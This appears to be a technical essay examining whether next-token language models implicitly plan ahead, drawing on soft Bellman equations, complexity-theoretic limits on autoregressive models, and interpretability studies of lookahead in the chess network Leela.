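Earlier researchers had also converted energy-based models into autoregressive ones, but they did it by training. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* treats autoregressive models as a special class of sequence-scoring models. It starts from an energy-based model that multiplies an ordinary autoregressive model's probability by a correction based on features of the whole sequence. It then trains a second autoregressive model to match the energy-based model.

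One way to do this is distillation, which draws sequences from the energy-based model and uses them as ordinary training text. This is practical only when drawing those sequences doesn't take too much computation. The paper's alternative draws sequences from an autoregressive model instead, and weights each one by its exponentiated score divided by its probability under that model. Training had trouble converging when the sequences always came from the model being trained, so the experiments used a separate sampling model and replaced it with the trained model only when the trained model had become better.

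The test data were strings of 30 random bits, each containing a fixed pattern that was typically 13 bits long. One of the whole-sequence features recorded whether the pattern was present. With only 500 training strings, the final model produced the pattern about 280 times as often as the original autoregressive model, and its average loss on new strings was 24 percent lower. With 20,000 training strings, the original model had learned the pattern and the final model's advantage disappeared.

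To succeed here, an autoregressive model has to account for how many bits are left. If exactly 13 remain and the pattern is not already under way, the next bit must be the pattern's first. The final model learned to behave as if it had the appropriate soft values, but the method gives no formula for them, and 30-bit strings with a hand-picked feature are very different from text.

Training a language model on rewards is the same kind of conversion. The best policy under a KL penalty is an energy-based model whose score is the reward plus the reference model's log probability (taking β as 1). Engineers can write this model down without any training, but sampling from it would take too much computation, so they train an autoregressive model to approximate it. In the version with an entropy bonus, any autoregressive model's expected reward plus entropy equals log Z minus its KL divergence from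 the energy-based model. In the two-token example, a policy that picks tokens uniformly at random has an average reward of 0 and an entropy of log 4, or 1.386. Their sum is 0.825 below the log Z of 2.211, and this difference is the policy's KL divergence.

*Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better* (Wang, Che and colleagues, 2022) uses the free constant in the logits to get an energy-based model out of an autoregressive network without adding any parameters. In the energy-based model, the probability of a prefix followed by a token is the autoregressive probability of the prefix times the exponential of the token's logit, divided by a constant shared by all prefixes of that length. Summing over the token gives a prefix s a probability proportional to its autoregressive probability times exp(V(s)). This extra factor is the softmax denominator, which normally cancels but here raises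 or lowers the probability of the prefix as a whole.

Training moves the second model towards the data using text that the network generates, with each prefix weighted in proportion to exp(V(s)). Wang and colleagues wanted to train the network on its own output, which teacher forcing never does, and they report better results than comparable models in language modelling and translation. Their V(s), however, measures the error in a prefix's autoregressive probability. If training succeeded completely, no prefix would need correcting, and V(s) would be the same for all prefixes of a given length. A network's soft values can therefore depend heavily on how it was trained, even when its probabilities are right.

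The closest precedent comes from generative flow networks, which build objects such as molecules one piece at a time. They are trained to generate each finished object with probability proportional to its reward, a positive number that corresponds to exp(R). They model probability as a flow from the empty object through partial objects to finished ones, and the policy chooses each next piece with probability proportional to the flow along that step. *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues, 2023) proves that the logarithm of the flow through a partial object is its soft value.

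Some objects can be built in more than one order. Suppose a molecule consists of two pieces, each A or B, and order doesn't matter. There are three possible molecules, and if all have a reward of 1, each should appear a third of the time. But plain maximum-entropy reinforcement learning produces the mixed molecule half the time, because there are two ways to build it and only one way to build each of the others. Tiapkin and colleagues correct this by adding a local reward, the logarithm of the probability of having arrived by that particular route. For the mixed molecule, this is log ½ on each route, so the two routes together count as one.

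In text, AB and BA are different sequences and only one route leads to each, so the extra reward is log 1, or zero. Tiapkin and colleagues note that the 2021 paper that introduced generative flow networks had already shown the link to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning for trees, a case that includes autoregressive generation. So the core mathematics of the equivalence was known several years before Blondel and colleagues applied it to language models.

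Blondel and colleagues describe their mapping as a special case of the soft Bellman equation, and of an older method for finding the best path through a graph, with the maximum replaced by a log-sum-exp. They add a derivation from the chain rule, which requires no reward-seeking agent, and an explicit inverse that recovers local rewards from any set of logits. They also use the mapping to compare how the two kinds of model learn from text, and to bound the error when an autoregressive model only approximates the right logits.

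## What kind of lookahead the equivalence establishes

Blondel and colleagues conclude from the equivalence that an autoregressive model "inherently has the ability to look ahead, provided that we can learn q appropriately". With the right logits, such a model matches one that scores finished texts, so its probabilities for early tokens must already favour those that lead to good endings. They present this as insight into how next-token models can plan ahead.

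To get from the algebra to planning, one needs five claims:

1. Every next-token distribution is also a distribution over whole texts.
2. The model's logits therefore contain a value of the future.
3. A network of feasible size can represent that value.
4. Training finds it.
5. A network that has it is planning.

The chain rule proves the first claim. The condition about learning q leaves open whether a feasible network can compute the values and whether next-token training finds them. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that q has a "dual task", because it must score the next token and estimate the value of everything that could follow it, using only the preceding text.

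Even if a network has the right logits, it isn't obvious that they contain a value of the future in any useful sense, or that having such a value amounts to planning.

### One distribution, many soft values

The soft value is not unique, because adding a constant to every logit at a prefix changes it without changing any probability. If c(s) is the constant added at prefix s, then

V(s) becomes V(s) + c(s)

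r(s,a) becomes r(s,a) + c(s) − c(sa)

where the last term is absent if a ends the text. Along a whole text, the added terms cancel except for the constant at the prompt.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that this freedom is complete. Take any policy that gives every action some probability, and any function v of the state. There is exactly one reward that makes the policy optimal and v its soft value function. They prove this for problems that go on forever with discounting, but the same construction works for text, where the reward is

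r(s,a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − v(sa)

with v(sa) equal to zero if a ends the text. Counting the unknowns shows why. The two-token example has three prefixes (the start, A and B) with two possible tokens after each, so it has six local rewards. The policy fixes only three numbers, because the two probabilities at each prefix must sum to one. That leaves three numbers free, one soft value per prefix.

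The table shows four ways to split the same model into local rewards and soft values.

| | Original rewards | Log probabilities as logits | All reward at the end | Values picked arbitrarily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V at the start | 2.211 | 0 | 2.211 | 0 |
| V after A | −1.307 | 0 | −0.307 | 10 |
| V after B | 2.127 | 0 | 2.127 | −10 |
| Local reward of a first A | 1 | −2.518 | 0 | −12.518 |
| Local reward of a first B | 0 | −0.084 | 0 | 9.916 |
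| Probability that the first token is A | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

In the last column, the value after A is much higher than the value after B, even though the model picks B 92 percent of the time.

Placing all the reward at the end looks like the most natural convention for judging the future, but it has an odd consequence. The sum over continuations of s is then the total exponentiated reward of every text that begins with s, which is Z times the probability of that beginning. So

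V(s) = log P(s) + log Z

where P(s) is the probability that the model, starting from the prompt, writes the tokens in s. After A, for example, this gives log 0.0806 + 2.211 = −0.307. The "value of the future" is the log probability of the tokens already written, plus a constant. A program could compute it, up to that constant, by adding up the log probabilities of those tokens, without examining a single continuation.

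The difference between two logits at the same prefix doesn't depend on the convention. In all four columns, the logit of a first B exceeds that of a first A by 2.434. This is the logarithm of 8.389/0.736, the ratio of the total exponentiated rewards of the texts that begin with B to those that begin with A. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (2025) states the same fact in terms of averages. At each prefix, the optimal policy's logit for a token differs from the average logit by as much as the token's Q-value (the reinforcement-learning name for q) differs from the average Q-value. The difference between two tokens' logits therefore takes into account everything that could follow each of them, but it doesn't show how much of a token's advantage comes from the token itself and how much from what follows.

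Some researchers claim more than this. *LC-ERD* (2026) sets out to prove that the logits of a model trained on next-token prediction are optimal soft Q-values, and that the model's own reward can be recovered from them. It argues that next-token training and inverse reinforcement learning from a fixed dataset have the same set of optimal solutions. But that set contains every shifted version of the logits, and each version yields different local rewards. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) makes the safer claim that a language model is an optimal soft Q-function "under some reward". This is true of any logits, even those of a network with random weights, because subtracting the next soft value from each logit always produces a suitable reward.

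A trained network has particular constants, and they might carry information, but the next-token loss gives no reason to expect this because it depends only on the probabilities. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) uses the negative log-sum-exp of a frozen model's logits as a measure of the model's uncertainty. In experiments with the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, this measure, averaged over the tokens that stated moves, had a correlation of 0.54 with how much rewards varied within a group of attempts. The correlation was indistinguishable from noise when the average was taken over the reasoning tokens or over whole responses. Even the 0.54 correlation is with the spread of rewards, so it isn't evidence that the log-sum-exp measures how well an attempt will go.

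### Far-sighted and short-sighted explanations

The same freedom has been useful in reinforcement learning since the 1990s. Engineers often add rewards to guide a learner towards a distant goal, but these can backfire. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes an experiment in which a learner riding a bicycle received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away from it. The learner rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

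Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of guidance that avoids this. The designer gives every state a potential Φ(s), and the learner receives the change in potential as extra reward whenever it moves. Without discounting, the extra reward for going from s to sa is Φ(sa) − Φ(s). The extra rewards around any loop sum to zero, and the best policy stays the same. If Φ = −c, this extra reward is the change in local reward from the formula above.

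Ng and colleagues worked with the ordinary Bellman equation. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that, with an entropy bonus, the only rewards compatible with a given policy are its log probabilities plus a term of this kind. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) makes the connection to language models explicit by identifying the potential with the free constant in the logits. The paper concerns direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. These comparisons can't determine the constant either, because every value of it implies the same preferences.

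Klassen points out that if the designer uses the optimal value function as the potential, the new value function is zero everywhere. Learning would then be easy, because a learner would only need to take the largest immediate reward. The log-probability column of the table is the soft version of this case. The same policy is therefore optimal for an agent that works towards distant rewards and for one that considers only the next reward. Cao and colleagues observe that many methods for inferring rewards treat the value function as constant, and so implicitly assume that the agent is short-sighted.

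These two agents would behave differently if their circumstances changed, which is why Cao and colleagues want to find an agent's actual reward and not just any reward that fits. Suppose every text in the two-token example now stopped after one token. An agent with the original rewards would choose A 73 percent of the time, while an agent with the log-probability rewards would still choose it 8 percent of the time. Cao and colleagues prove that observing one agent under two discount rates, or in sufficiently different environments, is enough to recover its reward up to a constant.

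The method assumes that the agent works out a new optimal policy each time. A language model with fixed weights instead gives the same logits for the same prefix, whichever reward we attribute to it. Anyone who calls a soft value "the future value" of a prefix has therefore chosen a reward convention, and needs separate evidence that the network uses anything corresponding to that value.

### Planning by counting word pairs

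Once we fix the constants by convention, even a table of bigram probabilities has a soft value for every prefix. Nobody would call such a table a planner, so having a soft value does not show that a model plans.

Suppose a corpus contains 100 sentences that begin "Someone who handles financial records is". Of these, 73 end with "an accountant" and 27 with "a bookkeeper". In a bigram table made from this corpus, "an" has a probability of 0.73 after "is". This entry can be computed by counting the words that immediately follow "is", without looking at the nouns. Yet it equals the total probability of all continuations that begin with "an", as the soft Bellman equation requires. The equivalence theorem therefore applies fully to this table, as it does to large language models.

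The theorem applies even to a model that is badly wrong about how real sentences continue. If we add 100 sentences about someone who lends out library books, all ending with "is a librarian", then "an" follows "is" 73 times in 200. The table therefore gives "an" a probability of 0.365 whichever job the sentence describes. The correct probabilities are 0.73 for the sentences about financial records and 0 for those about library books. The soft Bellman equation still holds, because it relates the table's next-word probabilities to the table's own distribution over texts.

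Defenders of the planning interpretation can fairly reply that the table fails precisely where foresight would help. Suppose each text lists ten three-digit numbers and a target, followed by either "yes" and a selection of the numbers that adds up to the target, or "no" if no selection does. Checking a finished "yes" answer takes a few additions, but choosing between "yes" and "no" depends on whether any of the 1,023 possible selections works. A model that matches this distribution has to get the first word right before it has written any selection.

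The model can't look up the answer, because there are about 3.5 × 10²⁹ possible lists, even before counting the possible targets. It needs a general procedure whose result depends on what can follow. That computation has to happen either during training or when the model runs. If ordinary text contains many early words that depend on facts about later ones that are hard to compute, matching ordinary text must take a lot of this computation.

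This reply rules out the bigram table as a model of such texts. But it assumes that the model matches the distribution, and a trained network may do so only on easy cases. For example, if every number on the list is even and the target is odd, the answer is "no" and no search is needed. A network that learned a collection of such shortcuts could predict "yes" and "no" much better than chance, and the equivalence would hold for it too.

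The people who wrote the training text may also have done the planning. Someone who writes "an" usually has the noun in mind already, so the text reflects that choice. A network could learn to predict "an" from the words "financial records" without representing "accountant" at all. Hanna and Ameisen make a related point about a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Its later tokens are easy to predict in advance, but writing them takes no planning. They therefore accept only causal evidence of planning, in which an internal representation of a later word causes both that word and the words that prepare for it.

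### Likely endings and correct endings

Even if a model matches real text perfectly, its values may not help it reach a goal. Blondel and colleagues note that if a model learns only from text, the reward of a whole text is its log probability plus a constant for the prompt. The model's values therefore reflect what people tend to write, whether or not it is true.

In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10 cents. Suppose 70 percent of the training texts give 10 cents as the answer and 30 percent give 5 cents. If the reward comes only at the end of each text and equals the text's log probability, a model that matches these texts has a soft value of log 0.7, or −0.36, after "10 cents" and log 0.3, or −1.20, after "5 cents". If the reward is instead 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an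 incorrect one, the value is 0 after "10 cents" and 1 after "5 cents", so the correct answer now has the higher value.

Likelihood and correctness can coincide. Checked proofs seldom contain a step that makes the proof impossible to finish, so a model needs some ability to tell which steps work in order to predict the text well. How far likelihood and correctness coincide depends on the texts and can't be inferred from the equivalence.

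Training on rewards adds a goal to the model's values but does not remove likelihood from them. With the text-trained model as the reference model and β = 1, an answer's score is its reward plus its log probability under the reference model. The scores are −0.36 for "10 cents" and −0.20 for "5 cents", so the optimal policy gives the correct answer 54 percent of the time. Its total logits still include the wrong answer's high probability under the reference model.

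Dividing the new probabilities by the old ones separates the two. The logarithm of the ratio is log(0.54/0.30) = 0.58 for "5 cents" and log(0.46/0.70) = −0.42 for "10 cents". These differ by exactly 1, which is the difference in reward.

For a longer answer, we can add these log-ratios over its tokens. If the policy is optimal and all the reward arrives at the end, β times the sum so far equals V(s) minus the value of the prompt, where V is the soft value measured from the reference model. *TreeBoN* (2024) proposes estimating the eventual reward of an unfinished answer from this partial sum, using a model trained by direct preference optimization.

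This is much closer to what people usually mean by the value of a position than a text-trained model's log-sum-exp is. It still depends on the assumption about when the reward arrives, because a different potential would give the same unfinished answer a different value. A real policy is also only approximately optimal, so the sum is an estimate.

### Stored values and search

A model could even have accurate values for a goal without looking ahead while it runs. In the Pittsburgh taxi study, a backward pass through the road network produced a partition function for every road segment. If someone saves these numbers for one destination, a driver can compare them at each junction and choose well without considering anything beyond the next turn. The lookahead happened earlier, during the backward pass. Researchers call this amortisation, because one large computation serves many later decisions.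 Search instead examines possible continuations at the moment of choice.

The difference matters when conditions change. If a bridge closes, a driver who follows the saved numbers will keep heading towards it until someone repeats the backward pass, while a driver who searches a map can take the closure into account immediately. While nothing changes, the two drivers may take the same routes with the same turn probabilities, and the soft values computed from those probabilities would then be the same under any given convention.

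A neural network doesn't fit neatly into either category. It has far too few weights to store a separate number for every prefix, so it must compute its logits from the prefix each time. That computation could include a small search over possible continuations, or a learned rule that recognises promising prefixes, much as an experienced chess player recognises a strong position without calculating moves. The equivalence constrains only the logits, so it's compatible with both.

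*Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* describes training an autoregressive model to match an energy-based one as "compiling system 2 into system 1". Psychologists use "system 2" for slow deliberation and "system 1" for fast intuition. On this description, the deliberation happens during training, and the model uses a stored evaluation at run time.

The same paper also tests a model that looks ahead explicitly. The network receives possible continuations of the prefix before it predicts the next token. On several tasks, this model did better than ordinary ones with more parameters. But the researchers could not rule out that on some tasks the gain came from the extra computation rather than from information in the continuations. So even when the network was given possible continuations, better predictions were not enough to show that it used them.

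## Whether a network can compute the value of all continuations

An autoregressive network has to compute its logits from the prefix alone. For some whole-sequence scores, this is far harder than scoring a finished text. Logical formulas provide a small example.

### Checking answers and counting them

Suppose the prompt is a formula and the continuation gives each of its variables a value, true or false, in alphabetical order. All assignments that satisfy the formula are equally likely, and the others never occur. Take the formula

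(a or b) and (a or c)

If a is true, b and c can have any values, which gives four satisfying assignments. If a is false, b and c must both be true, which gives one. The first token must therefore be "true" with probability 4/5.

Checking a finished assignment takes one pass through the formula, but choosing the first token requires counting satisfying assignments. If satisfying assignments earn a final reward of 0 and all others earn minus infinity, the soft value of a prefix is the logarithm of the number of satisfying assignments that begin with it. This is log 4 after "true" and log 1, or 0, after "false".

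A program can try all eight assignments of three variables, but 100 variables have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ assignments, even though each is quick to check. No known algorithm counts the solutions of every such formula in a feasible time. This is true even of formulas like the one above, made only of "or" pairs without negations, where setting every variable to true always gives one solution. If formulas may contain negations, even deciding whether the count is zero is hard. This is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of a problem whose solutions are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find.

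### A limit on models of bounded size

Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) used this kind of example to prove a theorem in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*. Their texts consist of a formula followed by an assignment that satisfies it, written in zeros and ones. Valid texts have weights that shrink with length, so that the total stays finite, and invalid texts have weight zero. Computing the weight of a finished text is easy. The theorem is that, if NP is not contained in P/poly, no autoregressive model can compute the next-token probabilities in polynomial time with a number of parameters that grows only polynomially with the length of the text.

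"Polynomial" means bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. P/poly is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time using an advice string of polynomial length that depends only on the input's length. Trained weights are advice in this sense because engineers can use any amount of computation to find them but then use the same weights for every prompt. The assumption is stronger than the better-known P ≠ NP, but most complexity theorists believe it.

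The proof shows that a model with the right next-token probabilities would solve the satisfiability problem. Given any formula, we write a related one that always has a solution, but whose first variable can be true only if the original formula has a solution. For example, we can add a new first variable z and let the new formula hold if either z is true and the original formula holds, or all the variables, including z, are false. The probability that the first token is "true" is then 0 if the original formula has no solution, and at least 1/2 otherwise. So even a rough estimate of this probability would settle whether the original formula has a solution.

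Lin and colleagues also prove that approximation is hard in general. For some easily computed scores, no model within these limits can approximate all the nonzero next-token probabilities to within any constant factor, even if the model can use randomness and every text is possible. A model may also rank finished texts wrongly, because a softmax gives even impossible texts some probability. For some scores, the model then ranks every impossible text at least as high as some possible text of similar length.

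If a model's size grows polynomially with sequence length, then beyond some length it must fail on some prompts, even with unlimited data and computation during training. Models whose size can grow exponentially avoid this limit because they can store the answers in a table.

For any fixed maximum length, however, a large enough table exists, so the theorem doesn't imply that a particular network fails at a particular length. The theorem also concerns the hardest formulas. Lin and colleagues leave open whether most sets of texts that are easy to check cause the same difficulty, or only specially constructed ones. They point out that hard problems of this kind are common in the study of language, including finding the best form of a word or sentence under Optimality Theory.

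*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) extends the concern to models whose output must pass a checker. It starts with an efficient autoregressive model and keeps only the texts that pass an easily computed yes-or-no test. If P ≠ NP, then for some models and tests, no efficient autoregressive model produces exactly the texts that remain. Combining a reference model with a strict reward, such as a proof checker's verdict, can therefore define a policy that no efficient next-token model matches exactly.

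### Writers who start from the answer

A writer can produce text that is hard to predict without solving a hard problem, by choosing the answer first. Someone who multiplies the primes 7 and 13 can write "The prime factors of 91 are 7 and 13" without factoring anything, but a reader sees 91 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. So the fact that people can't solve the hardest formulas doesn't show that such texts are rare in their writing.

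*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) uses this example with much larger random primes. An efficient program can produce these texts with exactly the right probabilities by choosing the primes before it writes. An autoregressive model has to continue from the product, so predicting the next digits correctly would amount to factoring it. The paper assumes that, for large enough numbers, no polynomial-time algorithm finds the factors with a probability above 1 percent. Under that assumption, any efficient autoregressive model's distribution is at a statistical distance of at least 0.99 from the true one once the numbers are large enough, where a distance of 1 would mean the two have no texts in common. Typical numbers are hard to factor in this example, so the problem isn't limited to rare, contrived prompts.

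The program that chooses the primes first has a private memory, since it stores numbers that don't yet appear in the text. In *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) prove that a program without private memory can approximate one with k bits of it if it is about 2ᵏ times larger. For 10 bits, that is about a thousand times larger, which may be practical. But one prime factor of a 300-digit number can easily take 500 bits, and no computer could hold a program 2⁵⁰⁰ times larger. Arnon and colleagues also show that this exponential increase in size is unavoidable, in the worst case, for methods that estimate the private memory from independent samples.

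A language model stores intermediate results between tokens, but it could recompute them from the prefix, so they don't count as private memory. Unlike the theorem by Lin and colleagues, the analysis by Arnon and colleagues also covers models that can sample the next token efficiently without being able to compute its probability.

In the other direction, *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) considers what would follow if there were no one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Every distribution over texts that an efficient program can generate would then have an efficient autoregressive model that approximates it closely. Cryptography depends on one-way functions, so most experts believe that they exist. Therefore, for texts that an efficient program can generate, the difficulty of computing next-token probabilities is closely related to the difficulty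 of breaking codes.

Writers often start from the ending, but most ordinary writing isn't encrypted. A teacher may choose an equation's solutions before writing the equation, but if the solutions are small whole numbers, there are few possibilities to try. These theorems allow for a network that computes the value of ordinary prefixes well but fails on prompts that conceal a lot of information.

### One pass through the layers

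A network can also fail on easier problems if it has too few steps to solve them. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which process the tokens of a prefix in parallel through a fixed number of layers. A longer prompt increases the amount of computation in each layer but not the number of layers.

Theorists describe the resulting limit with TC⁰, the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size whose components can also take majority votes. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers inside TC⁰ if they answer without writing intermediate tokens. The survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) gives the same upper limit for networks with a constant number of layers and finite precision.

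Suppose five numbered cups stand in a row and a prompt lists a long series of swaps. A finite-state machine can track the cups with only 120 states, one for each possible order. But under standard assumptions, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can give the final order in a single pass for lists of every length. According to *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026), constant-depth transformers are less powerful than finite-state machines under realistic assumptions. A transformer may therefore be unable to compute, in a single pass, a value that depends on many steps, each using the result of the one before, even when an ordinary program could compute it quickly.

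Writing intermediate tokens relaxes this limit, by an amount that depends on how many tokens the model writes. If it writes down the order of the cups after each swap, each new step only requires reading the last order and applying one more swap. For a prompt of length n, *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) explains that a chain of about log n reasoning tokens doesn't take transformers beyond TC⁰. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning* reports that a chain proportional to n is enough for everything a finite-state machine can recognise, and that T reasoning steps can simulate any Boolean circuit with T components. *A Tight Hierarchy* shows that even a small increase in the number of steps strictly enlarges the set of problems that transformers can solve.

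*Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a result by Merrill and Sabharwal that transformers with a polynomial number of reasoning tokens can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time. The cups problem is in P, but satisfiability is not known to be. A reasoning model could try all eight assignments for the three-variable formula and count the five that work. For the hardest 100-variable formulas, a chain of reasoning of feasible length would not be enough. The theorem by Lin and colleagues still applies to a model that writes a polynomial number of reasoning tokens, because the model's total computation is still polynomial.

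Lin and colleagues also analyse hidden tokens, or latent variables, which the model writes but the reader never sees. If the hidden tokens come first, the model can use them to choose an assignment and then write a formula that the assignment satisfies. Such a model can generate every satisfiable formula and no unsatisfiable one, which an ordinary autoregressive model of bounded size cannot do. Hidden tokens at the end of the text do not give the model this ability.

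The gain comes from the order of writing, since the model again starts from the answer. It can't do this when a user supplies the formula. But one visible text can result from many hidden ones, so its probability is a sum over all of them, which can be intractable to compute. The soft value is hard to compute for the same reason, since it also requires a sum over unseen text.

### How close an approximate model has to be

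Blondel and colleagues approach the question from the other side. They ask how much harm small errors in the logits can do, and whether a transformer can make the errors small. Let ε be the largest difference, over all prefixes and next tokens, between the network's logits and the ones that would match a given energy-based model exactly. Blondel and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the two models is at most

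2Tε

where T is the maximum length.

If every logit is within ε of its correct value, so is the log-sum-exp of the logits. A token's log probability is its logit minus the log-sum-exp, so it can be wrong by at most 2ε. A text has at most T tokens, so its log probability can be wrong by at most 2εT.

With texts of 1,000 tokens and a logit error of 0.01, the bound is 20 nats for the whole sequence. (A nat is the unit of log probability with natural logarithms.) An error of 20 nats in the log probability of one text would make its probability wrong by a factor of about 485 million. The KL divergence, however, is an average over the texts that a model writes, and errors in opposite directions largely cancel. Hoeffding's lemma limits each token's contribution to ε²/2, or 0.00005 here, so the divergence over 1,000 tokens is at most 0.05 nats. A few unusual texts could still have badly wrong probabilities,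 but the distribution as a whole would be very close to the right one.

So an error of 0.01 on every logit would be excellent, and Blondel and colleagues show that a network can achieve it. They use a theorem by Furuya and colleagues (2025) about approximating functions with causal transformers, in which each position receives information only from earlier ones. For any fixed energy-based model with finite rewards and any error ε, some causal transformer has logits within ε of the correct ones at every prefix. The embedding dimension, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, has to grow with vocabulary size, but real networks usually have embedding dimensions much smaller than their vocabularies.

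This result is compatible with the one by Lin and colleagues because it guarantees only that a suitable transformer exists for a given energy-based model and maximum length. The transformer can grow as texts get longer. In the formula example, we could replace the ban on wrong assignments with a large finite penalty. The approximation theorem would then apply, but the logits it guarantees would be accurate enough at every prefix to solve the satisfiability problem. So if the assumption of Lin and colleagues holds, the size of these transformers must grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the formula.

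Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that q has a dual task. A network that scores finished texts also has an advantage over the network computing q, because each of its positions can draw on the entire text. Blondel and colleagues leave to future work a formal comparison of how hard R and q are to learn, along with the effect of reasoning tokens.

### Chess networks

These theorems describe how the required computation grows with the size of the problem, so they don't show how well a given network values positions of ordinary size. Chess is a useful test because a search program can check the answers. The value of a position depends on a large tree of future moves, yet a network can choose a move in a single pass. Chess differs from text in that an opponent makes every other move, and the value is the expected result of good play instead of a sum over all continuations.

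Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on position evaluations from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine that searches through possible moves (*Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*). The network does no search of its own, yet *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) describes its strength as arguably approaching grandmaster level. A network of feasible size can therefore approximate chess values well enough to play strongly, though it might do so using only learned rules for recognising good positions.

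Jenner and colleagues looked for the mechanism in Leela Chess Zero, an engine that normally combines a neural network with search. They used only the network, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. The network reaches a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess with one pass per position.

To find positions that probably need lookahead, Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles, each with a single winning first move. They removed the puzzles that a weaker version of Leela could solve and those that Leela itself got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. They count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third.

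Their first test was activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board, then replaced one square's hidden state in the first run with its hidden state from the second. If the probability of the correct move falls, the replaced hidden state contained information the network needed. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move would end reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Excluding the first move's destination and any square changed by the alteration, patching the most influential other square reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

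Jenner and colleagues also found a route by which this information reaches the first move. Transformers pass information between positions through attention heads. In one head, a single connection often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Cutting it reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of the puzzles, a much larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together. Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. Stopping the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's destination reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles tested.

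Finally, they trained a probe, a small model that reads information from a network's hidden states. It identified the third move's destination with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. Together with the interventions, this is good evidence that Leela represents a later move and uses it to choose its current one.

Jenner and colleagues selected difficult puzzles that Leela solves, so the results don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions. Many involve sacrifices, and the effects were weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply didn't land on the same square as the first move. The researchers also followed only one line of play and didn't test whether the network compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network processes alternative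 sequences and can use information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How it does this varies greatly between positions.

The network may not choose the right move even when it has computed it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read move probabilities from each of Leela's layers and found 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not. The mechanism that Jenner and colleagues described was still active in these puzzles, and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles. In 68 percent of the failures, the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one.

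To test whether a general tendency towards safe play was responsible, Sandmann and colleagues shifted the hidden states near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7 percent of the 8,648 puzzles. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6 to 92.4 percent, although it failed some that it had solved before. The late layers still improve play overall. In a tournament between versions of the network that took their moves from different layers, the version using the next-to-last layer was rated 1670 and the full network 2268.

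Leela has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning from a given position. Sandmann and colleagues applied it to the position after the correct move and to the position after the move the network chose. In 97 percent of the failures, the estimate was higher after the correct move. Correct values at the next state therefore don't guarantee correct logits at the current one, because the network computes the two in separate passes and nothing forces them to agree.

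The training objective does not explain the failures either. Leela learns to predict how often a search visits each move, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the failed puzzles, an average of 93.1 percent of its visits went to the correct move. Leela's training targets therefore already contain the results of looking ahead, as do the Stockfish evaluations that Ruoss and colleagues used, whereas a language model trained on ordinary text has only the next token as its target.

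## Whether next-token training teaches lookahead

At each position, the only information about the future in a language model's training data is the next token. Blondel and colleagues prove that this is enough in principle to learn lookahead, because next-token training and whole-sequence training have the same best solution. Experiments on a small path-finding task show that a network can still fail to learn to predict the one token that requires lookahead.

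### The same minimum

Whole-sequence training fits an energy-based model by making the texts in the data as probable as possible. The loss for a text y is −log p(y), which equals log Z − R(y). Teacher forcing adds up the losses on the individual tokens, and by the chain rule this sum is also −log p(y). Blondel and colleagues point out that the true preceding tokens enter the loss simply because an autoregressive model computes a text's log probability by summing the log probability of each token given the tokens before it in that text.

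Suppose q and R can be any functions. The two mappings then convert every energy-based model into an autoregressive model with the same probabilities, and vice versa, so both kinds of model can reach the same average losses. The lowest possible average loss is the entropy of the data, which a model reaches when its distribution matches the data's. For texts drawn from the two-token example, this minimum is 0.672 nats. In an autoregressive model, 0.280 nats of this come from the first token and 0.392 from the second.

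To reach a loss of 0.280 on the first token, the model has to give A a probability of 0.08, the same value the soft Bellman equation gave. Yet the loss at that position doesn't involve the second token. Counting how often each token follows the prefix is enough to estimate this probability, as with the bigram table, provided the same prefix occurs often in the data.

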